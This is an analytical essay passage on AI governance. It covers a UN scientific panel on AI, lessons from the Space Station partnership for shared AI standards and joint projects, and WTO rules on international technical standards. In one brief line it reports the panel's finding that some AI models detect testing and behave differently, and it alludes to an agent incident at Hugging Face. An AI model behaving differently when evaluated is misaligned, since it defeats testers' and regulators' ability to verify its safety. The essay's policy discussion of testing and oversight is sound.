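The usual reply is to give outside testers better access and let the panel draw on what they publish. The panel compared the present arrangement unfavourably with those for medicines and aircraft, where independent bodies check the manufacturers' claims. It also noted that some promising methods, such as reading a model's internal activity for signs of dishonesty, work on closed models only if their developers give trusted evaluators deeper access. Finlay (2026), in *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few*, proposes linking the panel with the international network of government AI institutes, which already test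 models. Finlay heads the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings companies and researchers together. After the September brief, António Guterres urged experts from AI companies and safety institutes to engage with the panel, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance*.

This division of labour makes sense because testing and reviewing need different skills. Its weakness is that the institutes' access depends on national governments and on the companies' cooperation. American firms' cooperation matters most, and the US government voted against the panel. Public rules on disclosure would be a firmer basis for access than invitations. The EU, for example, will require providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents. The panel cannot campaign for such rules. When a reporter asked in July why it had not recommended an international body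 to check models before release, both co-chairs answered that recommendations were not their job.

### Less settled science

The IPCC took 31 years to call human influence on warming unequivocal, even though the physics was old and the question stayed the same. AI researchers have studied the current kind of system for only a few years, and the systems keep changing. Bengio told reporters that some colleagues think progress may soon stall while others expect it to continue exponentially, and that he did not know who was right.

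More data will not settle all of these disagreements quickly. The July report's forecasts of AI's economic effect range from a productivity gain of under 1 per cent over ten years to a tenfold rise in output if machines automate nearly all work. In one large survey of economists, AI researchers and forecasters, most of the disagreement remained even when participants assumed the same pace of AI progress. They differed about how labour markets would respond, so better tests of AI models would not have brought them much closer together.

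Panel members have tried to separate evidence from conjecture. The Straits Times' *UN AI experts warn against ‘apocalyptic’ rhetoric on risks* reports that, at an event in New York in September, Bengio distinguished what scientists know about AI risks from what they can only "plausibly" extrapolate. Barral and Ressa criticised apocalyptic language at the same event. Yet in the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's July press release, Ressa had said that the risks "to our species" were too high, which went further than the report. IPCC-style approval would not have prevented this either, because delegates negotiate the summary but not the scientists' interviews.

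One way to cope with limited evidence is to ask narrower questions. Forty experts could not agree on whether humanity will lose control of AI, but they could agree on what went wrong at Hugging Face. In its September brief, the panel described the agents' behaviour, concluded that the developers had neglected basic cybersecurity, and then discussed separately how the same mechanisms might work in more capable agents. It did not predict a severe loss of control, nor did it treat the uncertainty as a sign of safety. Planned briefs cover AI's environmental effects, child safety and whether existing governance instruments work.

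Governments could help choose such questions, as they do for the IPCC, and the panel has offered to take on tasks that UN members set. That would give governments a stake in the work without control of the answers, though they might steer the panel away from awkward subjects.

### What governments did with the July report

Governments received the report at the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, an annual UN meeting created by the same resolution. The meeting took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July, five days after the report's publication, so ministries had little time to study the findings. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* describes the Dialogue as the first international AI forum where all 193 UN members had a seat. Delegations from 163 countries attended, with more than 60 ministers, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’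 Summary finally published*.

Governments did not vote on the report, endorse it or negotiate a response. The Dialogue has no regulatory or enforcement powers, and its only written outcome was a summary by the two co-chairs, the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, which the UN published in September. The recurring themes were unequal access to AI, investment in poorer countries' computing power and skills, human rights and the protection of children. The co-chairs recorded that views still differed on the "scope, priorities and institutional forms" of AI governance (quoted in the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI*, 2026).

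These themes overlap more with the panel's findings on concentration than with its findings on control, probably because governments came with priorities already formed. In the consultations before the meeting, which drew more than 1,500 written submissions, governments were the only group to rank building national capacity first, while most others put safety first, according to IT-Online's *UN calls for safe and inclusive AI that benefits all* (2026).

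Outside the Dialogue, some governments went further. On 21 September, the day the panel published its brief on Hugging Face, 22 countries led by Finland and Norway declared that AI must remain under human control and indicated that the world needs an independent supervisory body, dpa-AFX reported. The shared date suggests that the incident influenced them more than the brief did.

The next Dialogue meets in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, and the panel is due to publish its first full report that year. This time the co-chairs, now from Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea, must hold consultations so that governments can agree "common understandings" on priorities for AI governance. The UN has therefore moved the bargaining from the scientific text to a political document that governments will write afterwards.

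This arrangement protects the science, but it does not provide for scientists to be present to correct delegates, as IPCC authors are. Under the resolution, the co-chairs are to take account of earlier Dialogues and stakeholder contributions, and the panel's only role in the consultations is to present its report. If the co-chairs invited panel members to answer questions while delegates drafted, delegates would get much of the benefit of having scientists present, and governments would still have no veto over the findings.

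The panel's future also depends on these governments. In September 2027 the General Assembly begins a review of the Global Digital Compact, the 2024 agreement behind both the panel and the Dialogue, and may decide whether to continue them. Governments also have influence through funding. The resolution provides staff support only from the UN's existing resources, and the July report lists only four outside donors: Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private foundation.

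## How the Space Station's partners made separately built parts work together

The governments behind the Space Station had to deliver laboratories, cargo ships and a robotic arm that would connect in orbit and keep working for decades. They left each partner in charge of its own parts, paid one another mostly in goods and services, and wrote precise rules for how the parts connect. Governments could write similar rules for testing AI and reporting accidents. Building a frontier model together would be much harder, mainly because a partner that left could take a copy with it.

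### Who decides what

The station's rules have three layers, each of which has to conform to the one above it. The top layer is the 1998 treaty, usually called the Intergovernmental Agreement. Its full text is in *Agreement concerning cooperation on the Civil International Space Station* (1998), published in the Tractatenblad, the Dutch government's treaty series. The second layer is four memoranda of understanding, which NASA signed with the Canadian, European and Russian space agencies and with the government of Japan. The third is working arrangements between the agencies, which fill in the details.

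NASA is a party to all four memoranda, while Canada, for instance, has none with Russia. The treaty also gives the United States the lead role in managing the station. NASA sets the overall safety requirements and is responsible for making the parts work as a whole. Each partner runs its own programme and keeps jurisdiction over its modules and its nationals on board. For patent purposes, an invention made in the Japanese laboratory counts as made in Japan, whoever made it. A partner can decide alone on design questions that concern only its own module and aren't covered by the agreed documents.

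NASA and the Canadian Space Agency's *MoU on Space Station Cooperation* (1998) lets the NASA chair decide when the agencies cannot reach consensus, but limits this power in two ways. A partner that disputes a decision may decline to carry it out on its own modules while consultations continue. The chair also cannot settle mainly political questions, which only consultation between the partners can resolve. NASA can therefore keep the station running when a partner objects, but it cannot order that partner to act on its own module.

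Control over modules also helped the negotiators get past a dispute about military use. The US Defense Department wanted to do national security work on the American parts without asking anyone. Canada, Europe and Japan wanted a station "for exclusively peaceful purposes", which in their view ruled out military activity. In *Beyond the ISS*, Cline, Finarelli and colleagues call the solution "constructive ambiguity". Each partner decides what "peaceful" means in the modules it supplies, so American plans for the European laboratory need European approval. Lynn Cline was NASA's lead negotiator for the 1998 agreement, according to Defense Media Network, and her co-writers also came from the world of the agencies they describe.

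The treaty also contains a mutual waiver of liability. If a Russian cargo ship damages an American module, the United States cannot claim compensation from Russia, and each government must make its contractors and users accept the same rule. Without the waiver, a partner might hesitate to connect its hardware to something worth billions of dollars. The waiver does not cover wilful misconduct, disputes over intellectual property, or claims by injured people or the families of those who die. The partners also remain liable to outsiders under the 1972 convention on damage caused by space objects.

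### Paying with hardware

Canada's contribution shows how the partners trade equipment for use of the station. Canada supplied the station's robotic equipment, including a 17-metre arm that moves parts around and catches visiting spacecraft. In return it gets 2.3 per cent of the power and research crew time that the United States, Japan, Europe and Canada share, and the use of 2.3 per cent of the space in the other three's laboratories. The memorandum sets out the whole division.

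| Partner | Share of power and research crew time | Share of its own laboratory space that it keeps |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 76.6% | 97.7% |
| Japan | 12.8% | 51% |
| Europe | 8.3% | 51% |
| Canada | 2.3% | It has no laboratory |

The United States gets 46.7 per cent of the European and Japanese laboratories because it manages the programme and supplies most of the services that keep them running. Russia is outside this arrangement and keeps all of its own laboratories and nearly all the resources it produces.

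Partners can also pay each other in hardware and services. Europe paid for the space shuttle launch of its Columbus laboratory by financing and delivering two of the station's connecting modules, or nodes. European companies got the work, and NASA didn't have to spend its station budget on the nodes. Between 2008 and 2014 Europe also flew five cargo ships to the station to cover its share of the common running costs.

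Cline and colleagues explain that the negotiators expected politicians to dislike sending public money abroad, so they wrote into the agreement that the partners intended to keep such payments to a minimum. Canada's spending on the arm goes largely to a Canadian company, MDA Space, which helps operate it. SpaceNews reports that the company's latest contract extension is worth about $182 million and runs until 2030. Partners that barter only have to agree that the exchange is fair, without matching it dollar for dollar. Agreement is easier when each side values what it receives more than what it gives up.

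The partnership's weak point is that every contribution depends on a national budget. Under the treaty, each partner's financial obligations are subject to the money its legislature provides, and a partner with funding trouble only has to notify and consult the others. Partners have kept contributing because one that stopped paying would damage a station it also uses.

### Fixing the connections and leaving the rest alone

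The station's first two modules were first joined in orbit. Zarya, which a Russian company built with American money, launched from Kazakhstan in November 1998. Two weeks later a shuttle crew brought up the American module Unity from Florida and connected the two. Engineers in both countries had to agree beforehand on the exact shape and strength of the joint, and on what would pass through it.

The partners record such agreements in interface control documents, which the agencies on both sides of a connection sign. A control board with a NASA chair approves any changes. A partner can appeal the board's decision and need not apply it to its own hardware while the appeal is pending.

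Under the treaty, partners normally exchange the data they need for interfaces, integration and safety without restrictions. If a partner has to hand over detailed design or manufacturing data, it can mark them as protected, and the recipient may then use them only for the station. No government has to transfer anything its own laws forbid, so export controls (government limits on selling goods or knowledge abroad) still apply among the partners. These rules let the United States and Russia join their hardware while still guarding their rocket technology from each other.

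Letting the partners build the insides of their parts differently has also had a practical benefit. Slides on lessons from the station, hosted by the National Academies in Washington, describe the partners' dissimilar hardware as an advantage when one type has problems, even though it means fewer common spare parts.

Docking hardware has the longest history of any of these interfaces. In July 1975 an American Apollo spacecraft docked with a Soviet Soyuz. Earlier docking systems needed a probe on one ship and a matching socket on the other, so two ships with probes could not connect. For Apollo–Soyuz, engineers from both countries designed a ring that could serve as either half. They agreed on the ring's geometry, but each side built its own mechanism behind it. The American mechanism absorbed the shock of contact hydraulically and the Soviet one electromechanically. The ships' cabins also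 held different gases at different pressures, so Apollo carried an extra module as an airlock.

Soviet engineers developed the design further for their Mir station. NASA bought the Russian mechanism for its shuttles, which used it to dock with Mir from 1995 and later with the Space Station. In 2010 the station's partners published a common version for any spacecraft, the International Docking System Standard. NASA's *International Docking System Standard (IDSS) Interface Definition Document (IDD)* (2022) contains the sixth revision.

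Builders must strictly follow the geometry in the International Docking System Standard, including the zones that have to stay empty. The standard also recommends design values, such as the ships' masses and the conditions at first contact, that make a successful docking more likely. It does not prescribe anything behind the mating surface, and each builder has to test its own hardware. The partners released a major update in 2015 so that companies and agencies outside the partnership could comment, according to NASA's *International Space Station Partners Release Major Update to Docking Standard* (2015). *Enabling Exploration through the International Docking System Standard* (Hatfield, 2011) explains that the partners published the standard because missions beyond Earth orbit will probably need several countries' resources, and a known interface lets those countries combine spacecraft that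 they designed separately.

The standard has worked. Astronauts fitted two adapters to the station's old shuttle ports, and SpaceX's Dragon has docked through them since 2019 and Boeing's Starliner since 2022. The 2022 revision narrowed the standard, dropping the common specifications for power and data connections and for the targets that guide an approaching ship, because lunar programmes had made choices that differed from the station's. The committee kept the parts needed for a physical connection. Roscosmos, the Russian space agency, is listed among the agencies that concurred in the revision, which came out in July 2022, five months after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. The standard isn't universal on the station, because Russian crew and cargo ships still use a probe and socket at the Russian ports.

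China is not on the committee that manages the standard. Since 2011, its spacecraft have used a ring of the same general type that closely resembles the one Soviet engineers developed for Mir. Published accounts conflict on whether China's ring would fit the Space Station's older ports, and no Chinese ship has tried to dock there. Both ports now carry adapters for the newer ring, so a Chinese ship would probably need an adapter of its own.

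This matters for rescue, one of the purposes of the published standard. In November 2025 China found suspected debris damage on the capsule due to bring three astronauts home from its Tiangong station. They returned in the next crew's ship, which left that crew without a usable ship until China launched a replacement about a week and a half later. No other country had a ship with a docking system tested at Tiangong.

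### Why neither side could leave in 2014 or 2022

The partners designed the station so that its American and Russian halves depend on each other. The Russian side provides the main propulsion, which maintains the station's altitude and moves it to avoid debris. The Russian side relies on NASA's large solar arrays for power, as SpacePolicyOnline's *Rogozin Again Calls for Lifting Sanctions to Preserve ISS Partnership* (2022) explains.

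The first serious test of this arrangement came in 2014, after Russia annexed Crimea. NASA suspended most contact with the Russian government but exempted the station. The United States had retired its shuttles in 2011, so its astronauts could reach orbit only on Russian ships. Dmitry Rogozin, then a deputy prime minister under American sanctions, suggested that the United States send its astronauts up by trampoline, and said that Russia would leave the station after 2020. The next year Russia agreed to stay until 2024.

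Rogozin was running Roscosmos when the 2022 invasion began. Soon after President Biden announced sanctions on Russia's aerospace industry, Rogozin asked on Twitter "who will save the ISS from uncontrolled deorbiting" if the West blocked cooperation, and added that the station does not pass over much of Russia. NASA replied blandly that it was still working with all its partners, according to The Moscow Times' *US-Russia Tensions Spill Into Space* (2022). In March, according to Daily Sabah's *Sanctions may lead ISS to crash down to Earth*, Roscosmos demanded that the American, Canadian and European agencies have the sanctions lifted, which none of them had the authority to do.

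Russia did not carry out the threats. In July 2022 President Putin replaced Rogozin, and the same day the two agencies announced that each would carry the other's crew members on its spacecraft, so that at least one American and one Russian would remain on the station even if either country's spacecraft stopped flying. Later that month Rogozin's successor announced that Russia would leave after 2024. The Ploughshares Monitor's *After the ISS* (2022) took this as a sign that the partnership was crumbling. But in April 2023 Russia committed to the station until 2028.

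Some of this was bluster. Julie Patarin-Jossec, who wrote a book about the station, told The Moscow Times that Rogozin had a history of fiery statements, and Snopes' *Is Russia Leaving the International Space Station?* (2022) made a similar point. The agencies also kept their technical work apart from their governments' quarrel. But other joint space projects that involved the same agencies, sanctions and Rogozin did not survive. Roscosmos withdrew its staff from Europe's launch site in French Guiana within days of the invasion, and the European Space Agency abandoned a Mars mission it had been about to launch with Russia. A partner could leave those projects without endangering a working spacecraft and the people inside it. If the station partnership had ended, Russia would have lost its only outpost in orbit and the Americans would have lost their main means of steering the station.

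Mutual dependence protected the station, but it did not restrain Russia in Ukraine, and it gave both sides a reason to become less dependent. By 1 March 2022 NASA was looking for a way to hold the station's orbit without Russia. That June an American Cygnus cargo ship carried out the Cygnus programme's first operational reboost, an engine burn that raises the orbit. A side that sees its dependence as a threat tends to reduce it as soon as it can afford a substitute. NASA has not fully replaced the Russian propulsion, partly because the station has few years left.

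### The partners' own lessons and the station's end

In their advice to negotiators of future projects, Cline and colleagues considered the lack of a procedure for admitting new partners a major oversight. When Russia joined, the other partners also reopened the text, and changes the negotiators had hoped would be minimal took about as long as the original talks. The station is a single facility with limited power, volume and crew time, so a newcomer's share has to come out of the existing partners' shares. They advised planning for new members from the start and deciding early whether to rely on one common agreement or on bilateral ones.

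They also wanted to give every partner a voice without letting anyone deadlock operations, and to set up a system of contributions that allowed barter. Since nobody can foresee every change, they recommended agreeing on a process for handling changes rather than drafting a clause for each one. For example, the negotiators had expected companies to do research on board, but some wanted advertising and tourism instead, and the partners found they had no common rules for either.

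The agencies also drew up a joint list, the ISS Multilateral Coordination Board's *International Space Station Lessons Learned as Applied to Exploration* (2009), which Russian and Canadian officials signed alongside NASA's. Karabadzhak, Satoh and Hufenbach (2011) describe its seven categories, which range from mission objectives to commercial involvement. The first lesson was to accommodate each partner's objectives, according to a NASA summary, which describes the growth of each nation's ambitions in human spaceflight as the station's most significant outcome. These accounts come from insiders who were proud of the project, and they contain less on whether it was worth its cost. But the advice about objectives fits what happened in 2022, when Russia stayed largely because the station served its own programme.

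*Mind the Gap* (Stover and Bukley, 2024) describes the plan to retire the station around 2030 and let private stations take over. In June 2024, NASA hired SpaceX to build the vehicle that will push the station into a remote part of the ocean. Johnson (2025), in *What Will International Partnerships Look Like Post International Space Station*, expects companies rather than governments to lead the arrangements that follow. If so, the docking standard may outlast the partnership that wrote it. Governments that buy time on a private station can change supplier, which the International Space Station's partners could not do.

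### What could count as an interface in AI

An interface standard for AI would set the form of something that developers, testers and governments exchange, and leave companies free to build their models as they like. The clearest candidate is a test format, which would specify how a tester presents a task to a model, which tools and how many attempts the model gets, and how the tester records the result. Government institutes in different countries could then compare their findings on different companies' models without knowing how the companies trained them. Britain's AI Security Institute took a step in this direction in 2024 when it published Inspect, its testing software, for others to use.

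Incident reports could work the same way. If every country asked for the same basic facts, such as what the system did, how much harm followed and which safeguards failed, regulators could pool reports and notice patterns. The OECD proposed a common format in 2025. A company would have to describe the failure but not the design of its model, much as a station partner shares safety data but protects its manufacturing methods.

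Security requirements, such as rules for protecting a model's weights from theft, govern what happens inside a company, so they resemble the station's safety rules more than its interfaces. NASA sets the overall safety requirements, and each partner writes detailed ones for its own modules. Governments could likewise agree on how strong an attacker a company must be able to resist, and leave the methods to national regulators.

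The last candidate is a way to verify claims about a model, for example that a developer used no more than a certain amount of computing power to train it. Governments would have to agree on what evidence counts and on a form that each side's inspectors could check. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) recommends research on controls built into chips and international work on verification standards. The paper is about a project run by the US government alone to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that at least matches people at all mental tasks, but Hastings-Woodhouse still wants the option of an agreement with rivals.

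Interfaces for AI would lack the main advantage of docking ports, which is that physics enforces them. A spacecraft with the wrong ring can't dock, and its builder bears the loss, but a company that files vague incident reports loses nothing unless a law or a customer penalizes it. Some AI models can also tell when they are being tested and behave differently, as the UN's scientific panel found, whereas a port behaves the same either way. A common format would make test results easier to compare but wouldn't ensure that they were accurate. The docking standard leaves testing to the builder, and an AI standard should not, because developers already control so much of the testing.

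AI standards would also have to change faster than the docking standard, which had six revisions in its first twelve years even though the ring's basic design dates from the 1970s. Testers would need to be able to replace a test's questions without renegotiating the agreed format.

### Proposals to build AI together

Some proposals go further and would have countries do the work jointly. The most modest is Ho and colleagues' AI Safety Project, which would have its own computing power and engineers, hire leading researchers, and get access to companies' models by agreement. The American and British governments would probably lead it at first, with AI companies and civil society groups, and membership would widen later. The project would publish its safety findings, while members could collectively own its commercially valuable inventions or license them cheaply. Ho and colleagues worried that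 it might draw safety researchers away from the companies where their work matters most, and suggested dual appointments as a remedy.

They also described a Frontier AI Collaborative, a partnership of governments and companies that would develop or buy advanced AI and give its members access. They thought a neutral coalition with strong technology might ease a race between states, because a country that could rely on the coalition would have less to lose by falling behind a rival. But spreading access also spreads capabilities that attackers could use.

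*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, by Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), makes the most ambitious proposal: a consortium that would be the only body in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. Its members would ban all other such work, guard the consortium's systems closely and share the benefits among themselves. Companies could still build narrower systems. The paper does not address whether governments would agree to the ban.

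In July 2026, Finke discussed a similar idea in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*. He assumed that the NATO countries and China had agreed to cap the computing power used to train AI, and asked when they could safely raise the cap. One possible answer is after they set up a single global project. Today's developers say they would like to slow down but can't, because competitors would overtake them. The managers of a single project could decide how much to spend on safety, and governments could restrict one body rather than many firms.

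Finke rated this condition high for verifiability, since everyone could see whether the project existed, but low for precedent and for preserving national sovereignty. Such a project might become more powerful than any one of its members, which few governments would want. If the agreement required a particular country to join before the cap could rise, that country could keep the cap in place by staying out. His final recommendation, which does not depend on a joint project, is a five-year limit during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for relaxing it.

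The Space Station is a precedent for building something together, but not for a monopoly. The treaty leaves each partner free to do what it likes in space outside the station, and the United States, Russia, Europe and Japan all kept their own rockets, satellites and research. The partners added a joint project to their national ones. The consortium would require the leading countries to give up their national projects, which is a much larger concession. Finke's global project would require nearly as much, because everyone outside it would remain under the cap.

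### Why a model is harder to share than a module

If Japan left the station and could take its laboratory home, the other partners would lose the laboratory and Japan would have a module with no power supply. Both sides would be worse off, so both have reasons to settle. The treaty requires any partner to give a year's notice before leaving. Its drafters worried most about Canada leaving, so they required Canada to also hand over the hardware, drawings, software and spare parts that the United States needs to keep the robotic equipment running, in return for compensation.

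A trained model is a file of numbers, called weights, so a partner that left a joint AI project with a copy would have the whole result, and the others would still have theirs. A year's notice would only give it more time to make the copy. The treaty requires a departing partner to keep protecting the technical data it received. An AI agreement could include the same promise, but the remaining members could hardly check whether it was kept. Finke puts the United States about seven months ahead of China in AI models, and one copied file could wipe out a lead of that size.

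The station's partners had to divide a fixed amount of power and crew time further to admit a new member. An AI model can be copied, so a joint project could give it to a hundred members as easily as to five, but each new member would be another place from which it could leak.

Computing power, however, is limited, as crew time is, and a data centre can't be copied the way a model can. A project built around shared chips would therefore look more like the station. Members could contribute buildings, electricity, hardware or staff and receive fixed shares of computing time, just as Canada receives a fixed share of the station's use in return for its robotic arm. A member that left would keep the last model but lose the means to train the next one. That would give smaller countries a stronger reason to stay than the United States or China, which can build their own data centres.

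Governments could also create dependence deliberately. Finke cites proposals in which each signatory holds a key to the others' AI infrastructure and can stop it by withholding the key. This would imitate the mutual dependence that the station's propulsion and solar arrays created. It would need hardware that all sides trust, and it could not stop a model already copied to machines outside the scheme. In a crisis, a government could also use its key as a weapon by halting a rival's data centres. Rogozin's threats pushed NASA to look for substitutes, and states would probably react to such keys in the same way.

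The strongest objection to a joint project is espionage. Researchers need close access to models to do useful work, and Ho and colleagues noted that such access could let them copy the weights, imitate a model by training on its answers, or learn enough about its design to rebuild it. Companies would resist giving this access for commercial reasons, and governments for military ones. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a finding by the research organisation RAND that, without their own government's help, companies may be unable to stop determined states from stealing weights. Inviting engineers from a rival state into the project would make theft easier.

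The usual reply is that countries can share work on safety and verification without sharing the models. Ho and colleagues point out that researchers can develop tests, and try to make a model misbehave, with the same kind of access as a paying customer. Studying a model's internal workings requires its weights, but older, less sensitive models may be enough for that. The project could also keep each team's information separate and review results before publication. These arrangements resemble the station's rule that partners share interface and safety data freely but protect design data.

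The reply is mostly right, but a test of whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon may itself contain dangerous information, and techniques that make a model follow instructions more reliably also make it more useful to an army. Members would have to decide case by case what to publish. Findings on older models may not hold for newer ones, so the companies' own safety teams would still have to do some of the work.

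The case for sharing is strongest for verification, because both sides have to trust the equipment. If American engineers alone designed a device to monitor Chinese data centres, China would have good reason to suspect a back door, and the United States would be just as wary of a Chinese device. Before the 1975 Apollo-Soyuz flight, American and Soviet engineers designed and tested the docking ring together before either side trusted a crew to it. Engineers from rival states could likewise build a monitoring device together and try to break into it. They could use ordinary chips and a model of no value, so that neither side would have to reveal its best systems.

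## How WTO law gives weight to international technical standards

A spacecraft has to follow the Space Station's docking standard to fit the port, but a company can ignore most technical standards unless a law or a customer requires them. The World Trade Organization doesn't write technical standards, but its Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade (the TBT Agreement), which took effect in 1995, gives governments strong reasons to base their product rules on standards that other bodies write. Those reasons apply only to standards from bodies open to every WTO member, whereas governments do much of their joint work on testing AI in smaller groups.

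### What the agreement asks of governments

The TBT Agreement separates standards, which are voluntary, from technical regulations, which are mandatory rules about a product's characteristics or production. A technical regulation may not treat imports worse than domestic goods or restrict trade more than a legitimate aim requires. Article 2.2 lists national security, health, safety, the environment and the prevention of deception among such aims.

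Under Article 2.4, if a relevant international standard exists or is nearly finished, a government must use it as a basis for its regulation. This does not apply if the standard would be ineffective or inappropriate for the government's aim, for instance because of the country's climate or a fundamental technological problem. Under Article 2.5, a regulation that pursues one of the listed aims and is in accordance with the international standard is presumed not to be an unnecessary obstacle to trade, although a complainant can try to prove otherwise. Being "in accordance with" a standard is more demanding than using it as "a basis", so a government that uses only part of a standard may meet its duty under Article 2.4 without qualifying for the presumption. The presumption also does not protect a regulation against a claim of discrimination.

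Article 2.9 requires a government to notify other members of a draft regulation that could significantly affect trade if the draft departs from an international standard or no relevant standard exists. It must do this while it can still make changes. The TBT Committee, which includes all members, recommends allowing at least 60 days for comments, according to a WTO compilation of its decisions (2017). The government must consider the comments but doesn't need anyone's consent. Members can also question one another's rules at the committee's meetings, which they do far more often than they start formal disputes. Article 5 sets similar duties for the tests and certificates that governments use to check products.

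### Which standards count as international

An annex to the agreement defines an international body as one whose membership is open to the relevant bodies of at least all WTO members, but the agreement does not list the organisations whose standards count. In November 2000 the committee expanded on this definition with six principles for writing international standards.

The openness principle covers every stage, from proposing a standard to voting on it. Transparency means announcing the work early, circulating drafts and leaving time for written comments. Impartiality and consensus mean that the process must not favour particular suppliers, countries or regions, and must try to reconcile opposing views. Standards should be effective and relevant, which includes setting performance targets rather than designs where possible and withdrawing obsolete ones. Coherence means not duplicating other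 bodies' work. Under the last principle, the development dimension, poorer countries should get practical help so that they are not excluded despite having a formal right to join. The same principles apply when an international body delegates drafting, so it cannot avoid them by handing the work to a closed group.

Weiss (2016), writing for ASTM, an American standards organisation, concludes that whether a standard is international depends on the process that produced it, not on the name of the body. ASTM has an interest in this reading, since it competes with better-known bodies. EU law, by contrast, reserves the term "international standard" for the standards of three organisations in Geneva: the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) and the International Telecommunication Union (ITU). The text of the agreement favours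 Weiss, but under his reading a well-known body could also lose its standing if it stopped letting some members in.

### Peru's sardines

In 1989 the European Communities, the EU's predecessor in trade matters, adopted a regulation that allowed only *Sardina pilchardus*, a species found mainly off Europe and North Africa, to be sold in tins as "sardines". Peru exported a Pacific relative, *Sardinops sagax*. *Trade Description of Sardines*, a case summary by the US trade representative's office, records that Peru complained to the WTO on 20 March 2001, relying on a standard from the Codex Alimentarius Commission, the UN's food standards body. The standard covered 21 species. It kept the plain name for the European fish but allowed the others to be sold as "X sardines", where X was a country, a region or the species.

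According to the WTO's appeal report, the European side argued that the duty to use international standards applied only to new regulations, and that its own predated the agreement. It also argued that only standards adopted by consensus count, and that nobody had checked whether Codex had adopted this one by consensus. To show what such products were called in European shops, it submitted labels from Pacific fish sold as "Pacific pilchards", and tins and supermarket receipts for other preserved fish such as herring and mackerel.

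The Appellate Body, the WTO's appeals tribunal, rejected these arguments in September 2002. It ruled that Article 2.4 covers existing regulations as well as new ones, and that a standard can count even if it was not adopted by consensus. It also found that Europe had not used the Codex standard as a basis for its regulation, because the regulation contradicted the standard. The tribunal agreed with Europe that the complaining country has to prove that the standard would be effective and appropriate. But it found that Peru had done so, since the evidence did not show that consumers in most European countries took "sardines" to mean only the local species. In 2003 Europe changed the rule to allow other species to be sold as "sardines" if the label included their scientific name.

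Peru won because an open body had already written a compromise, and the TBT Agreement required Europe to justify ignoring it. Peru could not have forced this change by arguing that its fish deserved the name. The 2000 principles played little part, and the first-instance panel had treated them as a statement of preference. They became much more important ten years later.

### Mexico's tuna

In the eastern Pacific, tuna often swim beneath schools of dolphins, and some crews find the tuna by chasing the dolphins and surrounding them with a net. The United States did not allow the label "dolphin-safe" on tuna caught this way, even if no dolphin died. Mexico, whose fleet relied on the method, argued that a regional treaty, the Agreement on the International Dolphin Conservation Program, contained a relevant international standard. The treaty's definition allowed the label if an observer certified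 that the crew had not killed or seriously injured any dolphins.

The first-instance panel agreed that the treaty's definition was such a standard, but found that Mexico had not proved the definition could achieve the level of protection the United States had chosen, according to the WTO's appeal report, *United States* (2012). On appeal, the Appellate Body held that the definition was not an international standard. States that bordered the area or fished there could join the treaty, but any other state needed an invitation, which the parties issued by consensus. Mexico argued that the invitation was a formality, but the Appellate Body disagreed because a single party could keep a newcomer out. It read the openness requirement in light of the 2000 principles, which it now treated as an agreement among WTO members about what the WTO treaty means.

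This did not change the outcome on Article 2.4, since Mexico had already lost that claim for a different reason. The United States lost on discrimination because its rules were stricter for the waters where Mexico fished than for other oceans where dolphins also died. It revised the rules twice, and in December 2018 the Appellate Body accepted the revised version.

Under the ruling on openness, a closed group may write an excellent standard and its members may put it into their own laws, but no other WTO member has to use it, and a member that does use it gets no presumption in its favour. The standard can gain legal weight if the group submits it to an open body, provided that outsiders can then amend it or vote it down. Openness depends on the right to take part, not on who attends, so a government that could have joined the drafting but chose not to must still take account of the result.

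In the same case, one panel member thought the American labelling scheme was voluntary, because shops could sell tuna without any label. The majority and the Appellate Body classed it as a technical regulation, mainly because it controlled every use of the term "dolphin-safe". A government that reserved a phrase such as "safety-tested AI" for systems that had passed its own test could also be making a technical regulation.

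### What happens when participants are kept out

Exclusion can also damage the drafting of a standard, as a dispute over wireless security from 2003 to 2006 showed. In May 2003 China issued a national standard for Wi-Fi security, called WAPI, and made it compulsory from that December. WAPI used a secret cipher that the Chinese government shared only with selected Chinese companies, so foreign manufacturers would have had to work through those companies to sell in China. American chipmakers protested, the US government took up their case, and in April 2004 China agreed to postpone the requirement indefinitely.

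China then submitted WAPI to ISO and IEC, where it competed with an amendment from the IEEE, a US-based engineering association. Some Chinese experts did not get American visas for a meeting in Florida in November 2004, and the Chinese delegation walked out of the next meeting, in Frankfurt. In March 2006 the national standards bodies rejected WAPI and approved the IEEE text. China appealed, alleging unfair treatment, and lost.

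WAPI might well have failed anyway, because it did not work with existing equipment and outside experts could not examine the cipher until China published it in January 2006. But the visa problem gave China a fair complaint about the process. Despite the vote, Chinese regulators approved Wi-Fi phones from 2009 only if they also supported WAPI, so foreign companies selling there had to build in a second standard that hardly anyone outside China used.

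Ten years later the United States had a similar problem with its own rules. In May 2019 it put Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company, on its Entity List, which bars American companies from supplying listed firms with certain technology without a licence. Huawei was one of the largest contributors to 5G standards. American engineers were unsure whether explaining a technical proposal at a meeting with Huawei staff counted as an illegal export, and some companies told their engineers to keep quiet or stay away. The IEEE barred Huawei employees from reviewing its papers, then lifted the ban within days. Huawei kept attending standards meetings, so the listing mainly weakened the American side at those meetings.

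The Commerce Department acknowledged the problem in June 2020, when it allowed companies to share some technology with Huawei for standards work without a licence. It extended this to every company on the list in September 2022 and widened the activities covered in July 2024. The department took more than a year to deal with the most urgent case and over five to settle the general rule. The exemption now matters for AI because the department put the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a leading Chinese research institute, on the list in March 2025.

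### The AI standards that exist

ISO and IEC write AI standards through a joint subcommittee, SC 42. Its secretariat is American, and it held its first meeting in Beijing in 2018. Any country's national standards body can apply to take part, so SC 42's standards should pass the WTO's test of openness. By August 2024 it had 39 participating and 26 observing members, 31 published standards and 35 more in preparation, according to *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024).

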